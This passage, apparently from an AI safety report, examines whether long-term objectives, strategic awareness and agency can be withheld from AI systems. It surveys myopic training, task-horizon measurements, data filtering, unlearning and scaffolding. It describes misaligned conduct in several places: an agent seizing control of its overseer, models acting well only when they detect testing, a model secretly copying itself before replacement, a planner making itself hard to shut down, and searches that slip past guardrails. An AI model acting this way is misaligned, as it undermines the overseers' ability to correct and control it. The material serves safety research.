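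This objection is weaker if an agent can have a long task horizon and a short objective horizon. A factory owner needs a system that keeps the factory running for years, but the system's own objectives don't have to extend that far ahead. MONA is an attempt to build this combination. But if MONA works only with an overseer who understands every step, the owner has to pay for the overseer and accept slower progress, and may prefer an ordinary agent.

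Carlsmith's other objection is that developers may not get the objectives they train for, because of goal misgeneralization. His example is a system trained to find the exit of a maze, where a green arrow always marks the exit. The system may learn to look for green arrows instead, in which case it will ignore the exit if someone moves the arrow. He thinks reinforcement learning on tasks with many sequential steps is likely to produce long-term objectives by default.

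MONA only partly addresses the second objection. It removes the reward for long-term strategies, but an agent could learn to value "getting approval" in general instead of "getting approval for this step". The two objectives would lead to the same behavior until the agent could influence later approval. An agent that valued approval in general would then have a reason to take control of the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA removes only the incentive that comes from reinforcement learning, and that a model might pursue multi-step hacks for other reasons. Before this training starts, a language model has also learned from a great deal of text by and about people with long-term ambitions.

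Training on long tasks might also produce a system that values quick signs of progress rather than long-term results, because, as Carlsmith notes, objectives with faster feedback have an advantage in training. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, for example, agents do better with a direct reward for curiosity, because finishing a level takes too many correct moves in a row for them to learn from that reward alone. Carlsmith also thinks that short-sightedness, as a fairly coarse property, may be easier to produce and check for than most features of an objective. Training on long tasks is therefore a reason to suspect that a system has long-term objectives, but it doesn't guarantee them.

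### Long-term ends from short-term steps

A series of steps can serve a long-term end even if each step has a short objective horizon. Suppose a politician who wants to stay in office for life asks an AI system each morning for the most useful thing to do that day. The system aims only to get a good rating by that evening. On Monday it suggests a flattering interview, in March it suggests appointing a friendly judge, and the following year it suggests changing the election law. The long-term objective is the politician's, but the system's skill helps to advance it. Software could make the daily requests just as well as a person.

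In MONA, the overseer supplies the foresight by design, so the method's safety depends on the overseer's goals. If the overseer is another AI model with a hidden long-term objective, it could approve steps that serve that objective, and the short-sighted agent would learn to take them.

Power can also build up without anyone seeking it. A system that manages a company's computers might recommend more servers every quarter because they help that quarter, and after ten years it would be running an enormous data center. But if its objectives really end with the quarter, it has little reason to resist a decision to sell the servers when the quarter ends. People could then correct the buildup, which a long-term planner would try to prevent.

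Some work is hard to divide into short, separate tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the AI-testing nonprofit METR, counts solving a thousand one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand. A takeover would probably be more like debugging, so whoever coordinated the steps would have to keep track of a lot.

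### What the growth of task horizons shows

METR measures task horizons by timing skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then giving the same tasks to AI agents. For each agent, it fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the time people needed, and the horizon is the time at which that chance is 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., March 2025) reported that the best models had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

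Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 the skills that matter for AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Their update added tasks that take people far longer than the earlier ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for METR's earlier plot, at which task horizons would grow eightfold in a year. The International AI Safety Report concluded in February 2026 that sustained autonomous operation was not yet feasible, but that conclusion describes an earlier generation of systems, because task horizons would grow almost fivefold in nine months at that rate.

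The longest measurements are the least certain. In the task set METR (2026) introduced in January, 31 tasks took eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them. It later warned that measurements above 16 hours made with that set were unreliable.

Models also perform worse on ordinary work than these measurements might suggest. METR's tasks have clear instructions and mostly have answers that a computer can check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. Tasks that call for judgment are harder still. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and that its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

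None of these figures measures an objective horizon. An agent that finishes a 16-hour task might be choosing each step for its long-term results, or it might be doing whatever usually comes next in a well-run project. The time horizon is based on how long a task takes a person, and METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. If developers lengthen time horizons by training agents on long sequences of steps, long-term objectives do become somewhat more likely. As time horizons grow, any fixed limit on the objective horizon also becomes less protective, because agents can do more within it. An agent that works five times as fast as a person could do 120 hours of human work toward an objective that ends in 24 hours.

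Researchers could try to measure objective horizons more directly by putting an agent in a simulated job and letting it give up some of its score now for access to extra computers that would raise its score on later tasks. By varying the size of the later gain, they could find the smallest gain the agent accepts. An agent that gives up 5 units for a gain of at least 2 on each later step, but refuses for less, behaves as if its discount factor were 5/7, or about 0.71. An agent that always refuses might have short-term objectives, but it might also dislike taking what it doesn't need or have realized that it was in a test.

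## Withholding strategic awareness, and its return through fine-tuning

A developer could also leave an agent's goals and planning intact but withhold strategic awareness by keeping certain facts about power out of its model of the world.

### Understanding power and understanding one's own situation

Strategic awareness is easy to confuse with situational awareness, which Uuk and colleagues divide into three abilities: knowing what one is, drawing conclusions about one's circumstances, and acting on them. For example, a model might know that it is a language model, infer from unusually tidy files that it is in a test, and behave more carefully.

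A system can have one kind of awareness without the other. A model that has learned the history of coups could explain how generals take over a country, yet have no information about what it is or who could switch it off. A customer-service chatbot might know from its instructions that it is an AI in a trial run, but not know what it could do with a bank account.

Strategic awareness gives a planner a reason to seek power, while situational awareness helps it avoid getting caught, for instance by behaving well when testers are watching. The two overlap because Carlsmith's test for strategic awareness requires a system to know that it runs on computers and that people can turn it off. Withholding facts about a system's own situation would therefore also remove some of its strategic awareness.

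### Which facts would have to be missing

An agent without strategic awareness would have to be ignorant of some very ordinary facts:

- Money buys computers, labor and influence.
- A program can run on more than one computer.
- Whoever controls a system can change it or stop it.
- False statements can change what people do.

Some work requires no strategic awareness. A system that predicts the shapes of proteins needs knowledge of chemistry but not of how laboratories get their funding. A system that runs a whole research project needs more strategic awareness, because it has to decide whether to spend its budget on computing time or on a technician, and to plan for the funder losing interest. A system that gives business advice needs nearly full strategic awareness, because advice about competitors, lenders and regulators is largely advice about power.

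An agent that understands how power helps a company needs to learn little more to understand how power would help the agent itself. If it knows that a company can do more with more servers, it only has to learn that it is a program running on servers to see what more servers would do for it. That fact about its own situation is tiny compared with everything it knows about business. For research and business systems, then, the practical version of the proposal is to withhold knowledge of the system's own situation and accept that it will have most of the strategic knowledge.

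This would still make some systems less useful. A model that writes machine-learning code has to know how developers train models, and a model that helps safety researchers design tests has to know what tests look like.

### Deducing a withheld fact

The main difficulty with withholding strategic awareness is that, as Carlsmith suggests, it could appear as a by-product of sophistication. The better a system's general model of the world, the harder it is to keep one part of that model blank, because the system can infer the missing part from the rest. Suppose a bookkeeping agent has never seen a word about AI. It pays the invoices for computing time, and it notices that jobs stop when the account is empty and that its own work log has gaps on the same dates. It could conclude that money keeps it running.

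*Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested whether language models can piece together a fact that appears nowhere in their training data. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements about the distances between well-known cities and a place called "City 50337". Every known city was at least 2,000 kilometers away, so no single statement revealed much about the place's location. The model could then often identify City 50337 as Paris, name its country and describe the local food. It did this without the distances in its prompt and without writing out any reasoning. In another task, a model trained only on individual coin flips could report how biased the coin was.

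The ability was unreliable. Models failed to learn some of the mathematical functions in the experiments, and smaller models had particular trouble with complicated structures. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task where the researchers compared them, so the ability will probably become a bigger problem as models improve.

Paris is also a famous city that the model already knew a lot about. The model had to connect a new label to an old concept, which is easier than inventing a concept that its training data lacked. Unfortunately, deducing a model's own situation is also the easier kind of problem, because a model that has read about AI systems in general needs only to conclude that it is one of them. Its own training can provide clues, too. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites experiments in which models could describe a behavior they had been trained to display.

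A reader raised a related objection to work by O'Brien (2026), who removes hazardous knowledge from training data. A model with no explicit knowledge of a weapon might reconstruct that knowledge from general physics and chemistry. To prevent this, a developer would have to remove the general knowledge too, or weaken the reasoning that makes the model useful. The reader added that language models had so far been bad at such reconstruction, though this is much less true of the models of late 2026.

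Making a model deduce a fact could still be worthwhile. Rathi and Radford (2026) point out in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that a model without the relevant knowledge has to reason a lot to make up for it, which gives a monitor more to examine if the model writes its reasoning down. This would not help with deductions like the one about Paris, which the model apparently made during training and never wrote down.

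### What current models know about their situation

Uuk and colleagues concluded from six studies that models lacked situational awareness. In the strongest of these studies, models in a controlled environment failed tasks that required it. Other studies found that models could describe their own training or recognize a test. But a model may recognize a published test because the test was in its training data, which doesn't require understanding its situation.

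The negative verdict was fragile even for the systems it covered, which date from mid-2025 or earlier. When Uuk and colleagues scored the studies more generously, it changed from "weakly implausible" to "weakly plausible". No other property's verdict changed direction in this way.

Newer evidence points the other way. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports that the model showed more signs of knowing it was in an evaluation. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute replayed a scenario in which an Anthropic model had attacked a real software project. Newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were in a test. The improvement is hard to interpret because a model might hold back only when it thinks someone is checking.

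Current models also have the knowledge that strategic awareness requires. They can explain at length what an AI system could do with more computing power, although it is less clear how much they use this knowledge when they plan. To withhold strategic awareness, a developer would therefore have to remove it from an existing model or train a new model without it.

### Filtering the training data

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Filtering removes text on a chosen subject before training, so the model never learns from it.

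O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (weights) from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They wanted the models to lack knowledge of biology that might help someone make a weapon, and they tested for this with a public test of related but harmless knowledge. Their stricter filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the total. A milder version used a small classifier in the last stage of training to keep documents that the stricter filter would have dropped but that contained only ordinary biology.

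The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version of the test, and O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of unrelated abilities. Fine-tuning on unrelated text restored none of the missing knowledge, while about 300 million tokens of relevant text restored some of it, though the models still scored well below one trained on the unfiltered data. Earlier safeguards failed after far less fine-tuning, but 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the original training data, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that it is not a large amount in absolute terms.

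They also tried to mislead the models by adding false biology to the training data. This worked no better than filtering alone, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. A developer trying to give a model false beliefs about its own situation might have similar trouble.

Filtering whole documents throws away long articles because of a few sentences, and it misses unwanted sentences in articles that are mostly about something else. Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead. In a passage about hydroponic gardening, for example, a token filter can remove a mention of salmonella and keep the rest. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology.

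The largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The token-filtered model scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. It did slightly worse than an unfiltered model in biology and not noticeably worse in other subjects.

Filtering became more effective as the models grew, but Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from a few examples the filter missed. Larger models also needed less fine-tuning, as a fraction of their original training, to recover the missing knowledge.

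### Unlearning after training

Unlearning trains a model to do badly on an unwanted subject it has already learned. This takes much less compute than training a new model, but it usually hides the knowledge without removing it.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, showed that a model can quickly relearn a capability it has stopped displaying. They trained one small model of 100 million parameters on English and Korean, and another of the same size only on English. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model until the two gave almost identical outputs, even on Korean text. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the bilingual model learned the language much faster, a difference that testing only the models' outputs before fine-tuning would have missed.

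The proposed remedy is to train a fresh network to imitate the unlearned model. The fresh network picks up the visible behavior but not the hidden knowledge, and in some cases it relearned Korean about as slowly as a model never trained on the language. A version that takes less computing power adds random noise to the unlearned model's weights, then repairs the damage by the same kind of imitation. At its strongest setting, this was as hard to reverse as perfect filtering and used 60–80% of the computing power of retraining from scratch.

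Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, ran hundreds of small experiments on models with 14 million to 1 billion parameters. They tried to remove the ability to write Python code and, separately, knowledge of hazardous biology. Almost every method worked at first, but fine-tuning typically restored what had been removed immediately. Their own method changes a weight only if the change doesn't damage the model's other abilities. It resisted fine-tuning 40% better than the leading earlier method. In the biology experiments, they allowed the model's score on a general knowledge test to fall by at most one percentage point.

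Hidden knowledge can return even if nobody fine-tunes the model. Companies usually compress a model before release by rounding its weights, which makes it cheaper to run. Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, found that this can partly undo unlearning in a model with 8 billion parameters. Unlearning often changes each of billions of weights by a tiny amount, and rounding erases many of these changes, just as a price raised from $3.00 to $3.0001 is still $3.00 to the nearest cent. Compression restored several percentage points of accuracy when the unlearning method had caused real forgetting. The methods that survived compression had mostly changed little to begin with. Sadhu and colleagues avoid the problem by making larger changes to about 3% of the weights.

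### Confining knowledge to removable parameters

A developer can also let a model learn the unwanted subject but force the knowledge into a part of the network that is easy to delete. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, did this with biology in a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. They reserved a small part of each layer for biology, and articles labeled as biology could change only those parts. They switched the reserved parts off for some of the other articles, so that the model learned to work without them. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

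The advantage over filtering is that this method tolerates labeling errors. Once the reserved parts have started to specialize, unlabeled text on the same subject also changes mainly those parts. Shilov and colleagues measured this in a smaller model trained on English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. They left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabeled. After they deleted the reserved parts, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on about 1 million tokens of it.

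After its reserved parts were removed, the Wikipedia model needed fine-tuning on 92 million tokens of biology to match an ordinary model. A strictly filtered model needed the same amount, while a model treated with a standard unlearning method needed 13 million. The Wikipedia data had contained roughly 137 million tokens of biology, so the first two models needed about two thirds of the original amount and the unlearned model needed about a tenth. This suggests that unlearning left much of the biology knowledge in the model.

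| Method | Largest model | Knowledge removed | Fine-tuning that restored it | Loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering (O'Brien and colleagues) | 6.9 billion parameters | Biology related to weapons | More than 300 million tokens | None found |
| Token filtering (Rathi and Radford) | 1.8 billion | Medicine | 13 times as much as for a standard unlearning method | Slight, in biology |
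| Unlearning (Sondej and colleagues) | 1 billion | Python or hazardous biology | Very little for most methods | At most 1 percentage point of general knowledge in the biology tests |
| Confining to removable parameters (Shilov and colleagues) | 254 million | Biology | 92 million tokens | Equivalent to about 5% of training compute, plus some loss in related subjects |

The rows aren't directly comparable because the models and subjects differ. The models are also all far smaller than the systems Carlsmith worries about.

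### Supplying the missing knowledge in the prompt

A user can restore withheld knowledge by putting it in the prompt, without changing the model. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and asked each one with and without a passage that contained the answer. The filtered models did well when they had the passage, so they could still interpret and use the facts they lacked.

Adding circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal processing of a subject, also made the models bad at using the passages. But no model that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood fine-tuning and a helpful passage together. Shilov and colleagues expect their method to have the same weakness, since it also removes only knowledge stored in the model.

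By the fall of 2026, O'Brien had come to think that *Deep Ignorance* was too optimistic. The paper had suggested that supplying information to a model would give an attacker little extra help, because anyone who could find the information could use it directly. O'Brien notes that he can write code himself but still gets enormous help from AI agents that run his experiments around the clock. He considers filtering insufficient by itself for models whose weights anyone can download.

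His concern is misuse, which requires someone who wants to restore the missing knowledge, but strategic awareness could return without anyone intending it. An agent that manages a company's purchasing routinely reads about budgets, suppliers and managers' decisions. Its instructions may mention that it is an AI, and its tools may show how much computing power it uses. To prevent this, the developer would have to filter what the agent sees while working as well as its training data.

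### How far the results carry over to strategic awareness

These experiments mostly remove a school subject, a technical skill or a language, which a filter can find by its distinctive vocabulary. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge from a small part of the training data, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity. In other researchers' experiments, models trained without toxic or harmful text were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behavior than unfiltered ones.

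Strategic awareness is a kind of knowledge, but it doesn't fit neatly on either side of this division because it comes from all kinds of text. Newspapers, novels, company reports and children's stories all show what people do with money and authority. A filter for one narrow area of biology removed 8% of documents, and a filter for power would have to remove much of the record of human affairs. Even then, the few documents it missed might be enough to teach a model what the filter was meant to withhold. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up basic French from English documents that contained occasional French phrases.

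The finding that unrelated fine-tuning restored nothing is also less reassuring for strategic awareness. A hospital could fine-tune a model on its billing records without teaching it about biological weapons, but those records show who pays, who decides and what happens when money runs out, so they would count as related text here. A company might therefore restore strategic awareness by customizing its model. The experiments didn't measure this, but researchers could test it by fine-tuning a filtered model on ordinary office documents and then asking it what an agent in its position could do with more access.

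Narrow facts about a model's own situation are a more promising target. Rathi and Radford suggest filtering out text about alignment and evaluation, such as descriptions of honeypots (staged opportunities to misbehave) and of methods for monitoring a model's written reasoning. They expect their results to extend to this text but have not tested that. This text is probably concentrated in recognizable documents, much like the biology in *Deep Ignorance*. O'Brien is studying how much AI safety discussion there is in popular training datasets. He notes that, without filtering, future models will learn from detailed post-mortems of a recent incident involving OpenAI.

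Such a filter would keep a model from memorizing tests and later recognizing them, but the model could still notice that the company in a test has no customers and that every email arrived on the same day. Researchers could measure how much models rely on memory and how much on inference by training two models, one without any text about AI testing, and giving both the same published and new tests. If the filtered model recognized the new tests as often as the other model did, it would be relying on inference, and filtering would offer little protection.

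Ignorance could also make an agent less careful. A system that didn't understand power could not tell when it was accumulating too much, or when a user's request would help someone take over a government. Rathi and Radford partly answer this worry. They taught their models to refuse medical questions, and the best token-filtered model refused about twice as often as an unfiltered one, without refusing ordinary questions more often. But it seems to have done so by telling unfamiliar text from familiar, and the filtered models were poor at distinguishing one branch of medicine from another. An agent told to use only as much access as a task requires would have to make that kind of fine distinction, and it would need some understanding of power to do so.

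## How scaffolding and agent training supply the missing property

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, while a scaffold (often called a harness) leaves them unchanged but can still give the whole system a property the model lacks. Anyone who says that an AI "doesn't plan" or "has no autonomy" therefore has to specify whether they mean the model or the whole system.

### The model, the system and the organization

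Suppose an insurance company uses a model that only estimates what each claim will cost. The model has no goal and takes no action. The software around it pays small claims automatically and sends large ones to a clerk, so the deployed system has some autonomy. The company wants to make a profit and lowers the limit for automatic payment when profits fall, so the organization has goals and plans even though none of its software does.

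What has to lack the property depends on the route to catastrophe. For power-seeking AI, the deployed system has to lack it, because Carlsmith allows that several systems can together make up an agentic planner even if none of them is one. For misuse, the organization would have to lack it, which isn't possible because people already have goals and plans.

A developer can usually make promises only about the model. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) point out in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that customers can build a model into any number of scaffolds, most of which the developer neither writes nor controls.

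### Building an agent from a text predictor

Suppose someone who wants to rent out an apartment has a model that only predicts text. Given the words "The best first step is", the model continues with "to write an advertisement" and stops. A programmer can turn it into an agent in four steps:

1. Add a loop. A short program sends the model the goal and a record of what has happened so far, adds the model's next step to the record, and sends everything back. The system gains persistence, because it keeps working without anyone typing a new request.
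2. Add memory. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, note that a model retains nothing between steps except what the scaffold puts back into its prompt. If the scaffold saves notes and retrieves them later, the system can work toward outcomes that are months away.
3. Add tools. The scaffold carries out commands that the model writes, such as sending an email or moving money, so the system gains affordances. It also gains autonomy if the scaffold doesn't wait for a person to approve each command. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, place these approval checkpoints in the software around the model, so an owner can change a system's autonomy without touching the model.
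4. Add a second model that checks plans. The first model proposes several steps, the second estimates how likely each is to get the apartment rented, and the scaffold carries out the step with the highest estimate. The system gains goal-directedness, because it now selects actions for their expected outcomes.

The last step takes about one line of code:

chosen step = the step a with the largest Q(apartment rented | record so far, do(a)),

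where Q is the second model's estimate. With this line, the system fits Carlsmith's definition of an agentic planner, although one model only writes plausible suggestions and the other only makes forecasts. METR's *Measuring Time Horizon Using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes a real scaffold, Triframe, that works in much the same way. Before every action, one copy of the model gives strategic advice, several copies propose actions, and others compare the proposals. The scaffold carries out only the top-rated one.

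Strategic awareness can arrive with the tools, through the emails and accounts that the agent reads.

*Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) shows that a scaffold can add an ability the model lacks, so planning by a scaffolded model doesn't show that the model could already plan by itself. For example, a model might be able to tell only whether a direct road joins two towns. A scaffold can use that model to find out whether any route connects two distant towns, by keeping a list of the towns it has reached and checking the roads out of each one. Assuming a widely believed conjecture about computational complexity, Gai and colleagues prove that a model with a fixed number of layers can't solve every such route problem by itself, even if it writes out a short chain of reasoning first.

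They found a similar gap with a small language model on competition mathematics. A scaffold that called the model 85 times and combined its answers got 43.6% of the problems right. When they trained the same model on transcripts of this process and had it answer in a single pass, its score leveled off at about 36%. A model with more than twice as many parameters closed the gap. An inspector who tested the small model without the scaffold would have underestimated what the whole system could do.

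### The automated chief executive

Carlsmith gives a toy example of a company that automates its chief executive's long-term planning with several models. One model forecasts how a plan would affect earnings, and another proposes plans that the forecaster rates highly. A third predicts whether a panel of human judges would consider a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the chosen plan into tasks for other systems. The combined system tries to raise earnings even if none of the individual models does.

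Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system is considering three plans and will carry out the most profitable one that has at least a 90% chance of approval:

| Plan | Forecast extra earnings | Chance that the judges would approve |
|---|---|---|
| Cut delivery costs | $10 million | 99% |
| Buy the only supplier of a part that rivals need | $25 million | 92% |
| Bribe an official | $40 million | 1% |

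The system buys the supplier and gains power over the company's rivals. If the supplier refuses to sell, the system looks for another plan that earns nearly as much, as an ambitious human executive would. Carlsmith stresses that somebody designed the combination to plan this way.

The argument about power therefore applies to the combination. For example, a proposed plan might store all the company's records in a format only this system can read. The forecaster might rate the plan highly because a replacement system would earn less, and the judges might see nothing wrong with it. The company would then find the system hard to switch off, even though no model in it is averse to being switched off.

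Splitting the work makes it easier for people to take over part of it, such as judging the plans, which Carlsmith thinks could be a useful check. He adds that if the person's work doesn't meaningfully constrain what the system does, it may not matter whether a person or a machine does that work.

### Agency in visible code

Bengio and colleagues, who designed Scientist AI, accept that people can build agents out of non-agentic parts. Their 2026 paper puts any agency that a task requires into "explicit, auditable scaffolding code", and the non-agentic Predictor checks the proposed actions for harm. They write that their guarantees don't rule out using the Predictor as part of an agentic system, but the guarantees don't cover the agent.

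If the deployed system must lack goals, writing a goal into the scaffolding code fails to meet that requirement. It is still better than a model with hidden goals. An auditor can read the goal in the code, look up why one action scored higher than another, and delete a line. Nobody can reliably do any of this with a goal spread across billions of weights. The component that makes the forecasts was also never rewarded in training for what happens after it makes a forecast, so it has less incentive to make a dangerous plan look safe.

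However, reading a goal doesn't reveal everything it will lead to. "Maximize long-term earnings" is a clear instruction, but an auditor couldn't tell from it that the system would buy a supplier.

A search through many plans also tends to find the guardrail's mistakes. If a guardrail wrongly approves one harmful plan in 1,000, such approvals will be rare when it checks only a few harmful plans a year. But if a scaffold generates 10,000 harmful, profitable plans while searching for the best one, about ten will get through, and the scaffold may well choose one of them. A Predictor that is safe when people ask it ordinary questions could therefore be much less safe inside a planner.

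### What loops alone achieved in 2023

In 2023 many people tried to build agents in roughly this way. Programs such as AutoGPT put OpenAI's GPT-4 in a loop with memory and web access and let it write its own instructions for each next step. They became famous within weeks but mostly failed at real work, because they repeated themselves, lost track of the goal or got stuck on side tasks.

Tests of programming ability gave similar results. SWE-bench, a test made from real problems in published software, appeared in October 2023. According to *Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle* (2026), no system could then solve more than about 2% of the problems. A scaffold called SWE-agent raised this to 12.5% with the same model by giving it simple commands for browsing, editing and testing code.

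Arithmetic helps explain why loops disappointed. Suppose a task takes 50 steps and any uncorrected mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish only 8% of such tasks. If a second model catches and corrects nine out of ten mistakes, each step is right about 99.5% of the time, and the system finishes 78%. The same loop can therefore be nearly useless with one model and quite effective with a slightly better one. The checker helps only if it can recognize a mistake, which the models of 2023 often couldn't.

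Reid and colleagues conclude that a scaffold is "necessary but not sufficient" for a competent agent. They attribute much of current agents' ability to training at AI companies, particularly reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which software checks the result of a task such as repairing a program. The model learns to plan several steps, use tools and react to what happens. The method works best where a computer can check the answer, so agents are better at programming than at law.

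### One model in several scaffolds

If training now supplies most of the agency, changing the scaffold around a trained model should matter less than it used to. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed. Zhang and colleagues argue that, for long tasks and models of similar ability, the scaffold often matters more than the model. *SWE-Serve* (2026), a test of 53 programming tasks about software for running AI models, suggests the opposite, as does part of the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026). The table gives the percentage of tasks that each model completed.

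| Source | Model | One scaffold | Another scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34% (general-purpose) | 68% (SWE-agent) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.9% (standardized) | 55.4% (Claude Code) |
| *From Question Answering to Task Completion* | Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8% (minimal) | 77.6% (OpenHands) |
| *SWE-Serve* | GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.5% (minimal) | 73.6% (Codex) |
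| *SWE-Serve* | Claude Opus 5 | 75.5% (minimal) | 69.8% (Claude Code) |

The minimal scaffold in the last three rows is a general-purpose program of roughly 100 lines, while Codex and Claude Code are elaborate products that OpenAI and Anthropic built for their own models. METR also found no clear advantage for these products when it measured the task horizons of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5. This may be partly because the companies designed them for use with a person present. In Codex, GPT-5 sometimes ended its work by offering further help, although there was no user.

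The most careful comparison found larger effects. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five models in each of three scaffolds, using the same questions, which required web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. On the harder questions, the choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy by 28 percentage points, but GPT-5.5's by only 6. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds, but the results did not support this. The 28-point difference excludes runs affected by a technical fault, and counting those runs as failures reduces it to 14 points. The simplest scaffold also had somewhat different tools, which may explain part of the difference.

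*HarnessX* (2026), which describes software that automatically improves scaffolds, does fit Starace's prediction. On simulated household tasks, the improved scaffold raised the success rate by 44 points for a small model and by 11 for the much stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6.

More work on a scaffold doesn't always help, though. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) tested 35 successive releases of one scaffold, all running the same model. The share of problems solved varied between 23% and 39%, with no statistically significant upward trend.

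Zhang and colleagues are probably right about leading models that are close in ability. In one of their examples, six such models scored within 4.9 points of each other in the same scaffold, while changing the scaffold changed one model's score by 9.5 points. But the differences are much larger across a wider range of models. In *SWE-Serve*, 11 models in the same minimal scaffold scored from 35% to 75%.

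The more important comparison for withholding is between a model trained to act and one without that training. None of these studies makes this comparison, because they used commercial models that had already learned to use tools. Researchers could test this directly by putting a model trained only to predict text into the best scaffolds of 2026 and comparing it with an agent-trained version of the same model.

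### Separating training from scaffolding

Some studies vary the training and the scaffold separately. *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applied reinforcement learning to one open model in three scaffolds and measured how many problems it solved on a checked subset of SWE-bench.

| Scaffold | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 64.0% | 70.4% | 6.4 points |
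| Claude Code | 62.4% | 68.2% | 5.8 points |
| OpenCode | 57.2% | 66.6% | 9.4 points |

Training helped about as much as switching from the worst scaffold to the best. It also narrowed the gap between those two scaffolds from 6.8 points to 3.8, as one would expect if the model was learning to do some of what the better scaffold had done for it.

What a model learns in one scaffold may not carry over to another. *Orchard* (2026) fine-tuned a model on 12,000 successful runs recorded in one simple scaffold. The model then solved 57.9% of problems in that scaffold but only 19.0% in a different one. A developer who tested it only in the second scaffold might have concluded it was a poor agent. Training on more varied tools and formats seems to reduce this dependence. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) attributes a model's consistent performance across several scaffolds to such variety.

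Training can also move a property from the scaffold into the model. *Training with Harnesses* (2026) describes models that learned from their own work inside a scaffold, such as one that made them plan a mathematical solution before writing it. After this training, they did as well or better without the scaffold, and on a legal test, putting it back could interfere with what they had learned. *DCAS* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about planning in programming agents. Gai and colleagues' small model could not internalize its scaffold, but they found that a larger model or a longer chain of reasoning can compensate.

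Training a model to imitate an agent's past runs weakens the case for putting agency in visible code. A company could run a well-audited planner for a year, save its most successful runs, and train the next model to imitate them. The new model would be faster and cheaper because it would need fewer calls, but the planning would be in the weights, where no auditor could read it. If the company did this to a Scientist AI Predictor, it would also break the rule against selecting Predictors by the consequences of their answers.

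### Whether safety findings survive a scaffold

A developer who withholds a property will usually test the bare model to confirm the property is absent. Two papers from 2026 examine whether safety findings about a bare model still hold once the model is in a scaffold.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young criticize tests that describe a situation to a model and ask what it would do. They argue that the answers often won't match how an agent built on the model would behave. For example, a test might tell a model that its developer will replace it tomorrow and ask whether it would secretly copy itself. An agent in that situation would instead see messages about lunch, a fire safety policy, and an email that mentions tomorrow's update. It would have to work out what the email meant and what it could do about it. It could also take many small steps and respond to their results, whereas the test allows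 only a yes or no. The scaffold's memory and planning prompts would also change how the agent processed this information.

They cite experiments in which models refused harmful requests in conversation but often carried out the same requests as agents. They call this evidence preliminary and consider the general question open.

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, measured how scaffolding affects models' scores on standard safety tests. Six models answered questions about social bias, truthfulness, excessive refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), both directly and through three scaffolds, for a total of 60,112 scored answers. A simple loop and a scaffold with several cooperating agents each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 percentage points. A third scaffold, which divided each question among several copies of the model and combined their answers,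 lowered it by 7.3 points.

Much of that drop may come from the format of the questions. When the third scaffold divided a multiple-choice question, it usually left out the answer options, and Gringras found that removing the options can change a score by 5 to 20 points even without a scaffold. The effect also varied widely between models. With this scaffold, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points worse on sycophancy, while Llama 4 scored 18.8 points better.

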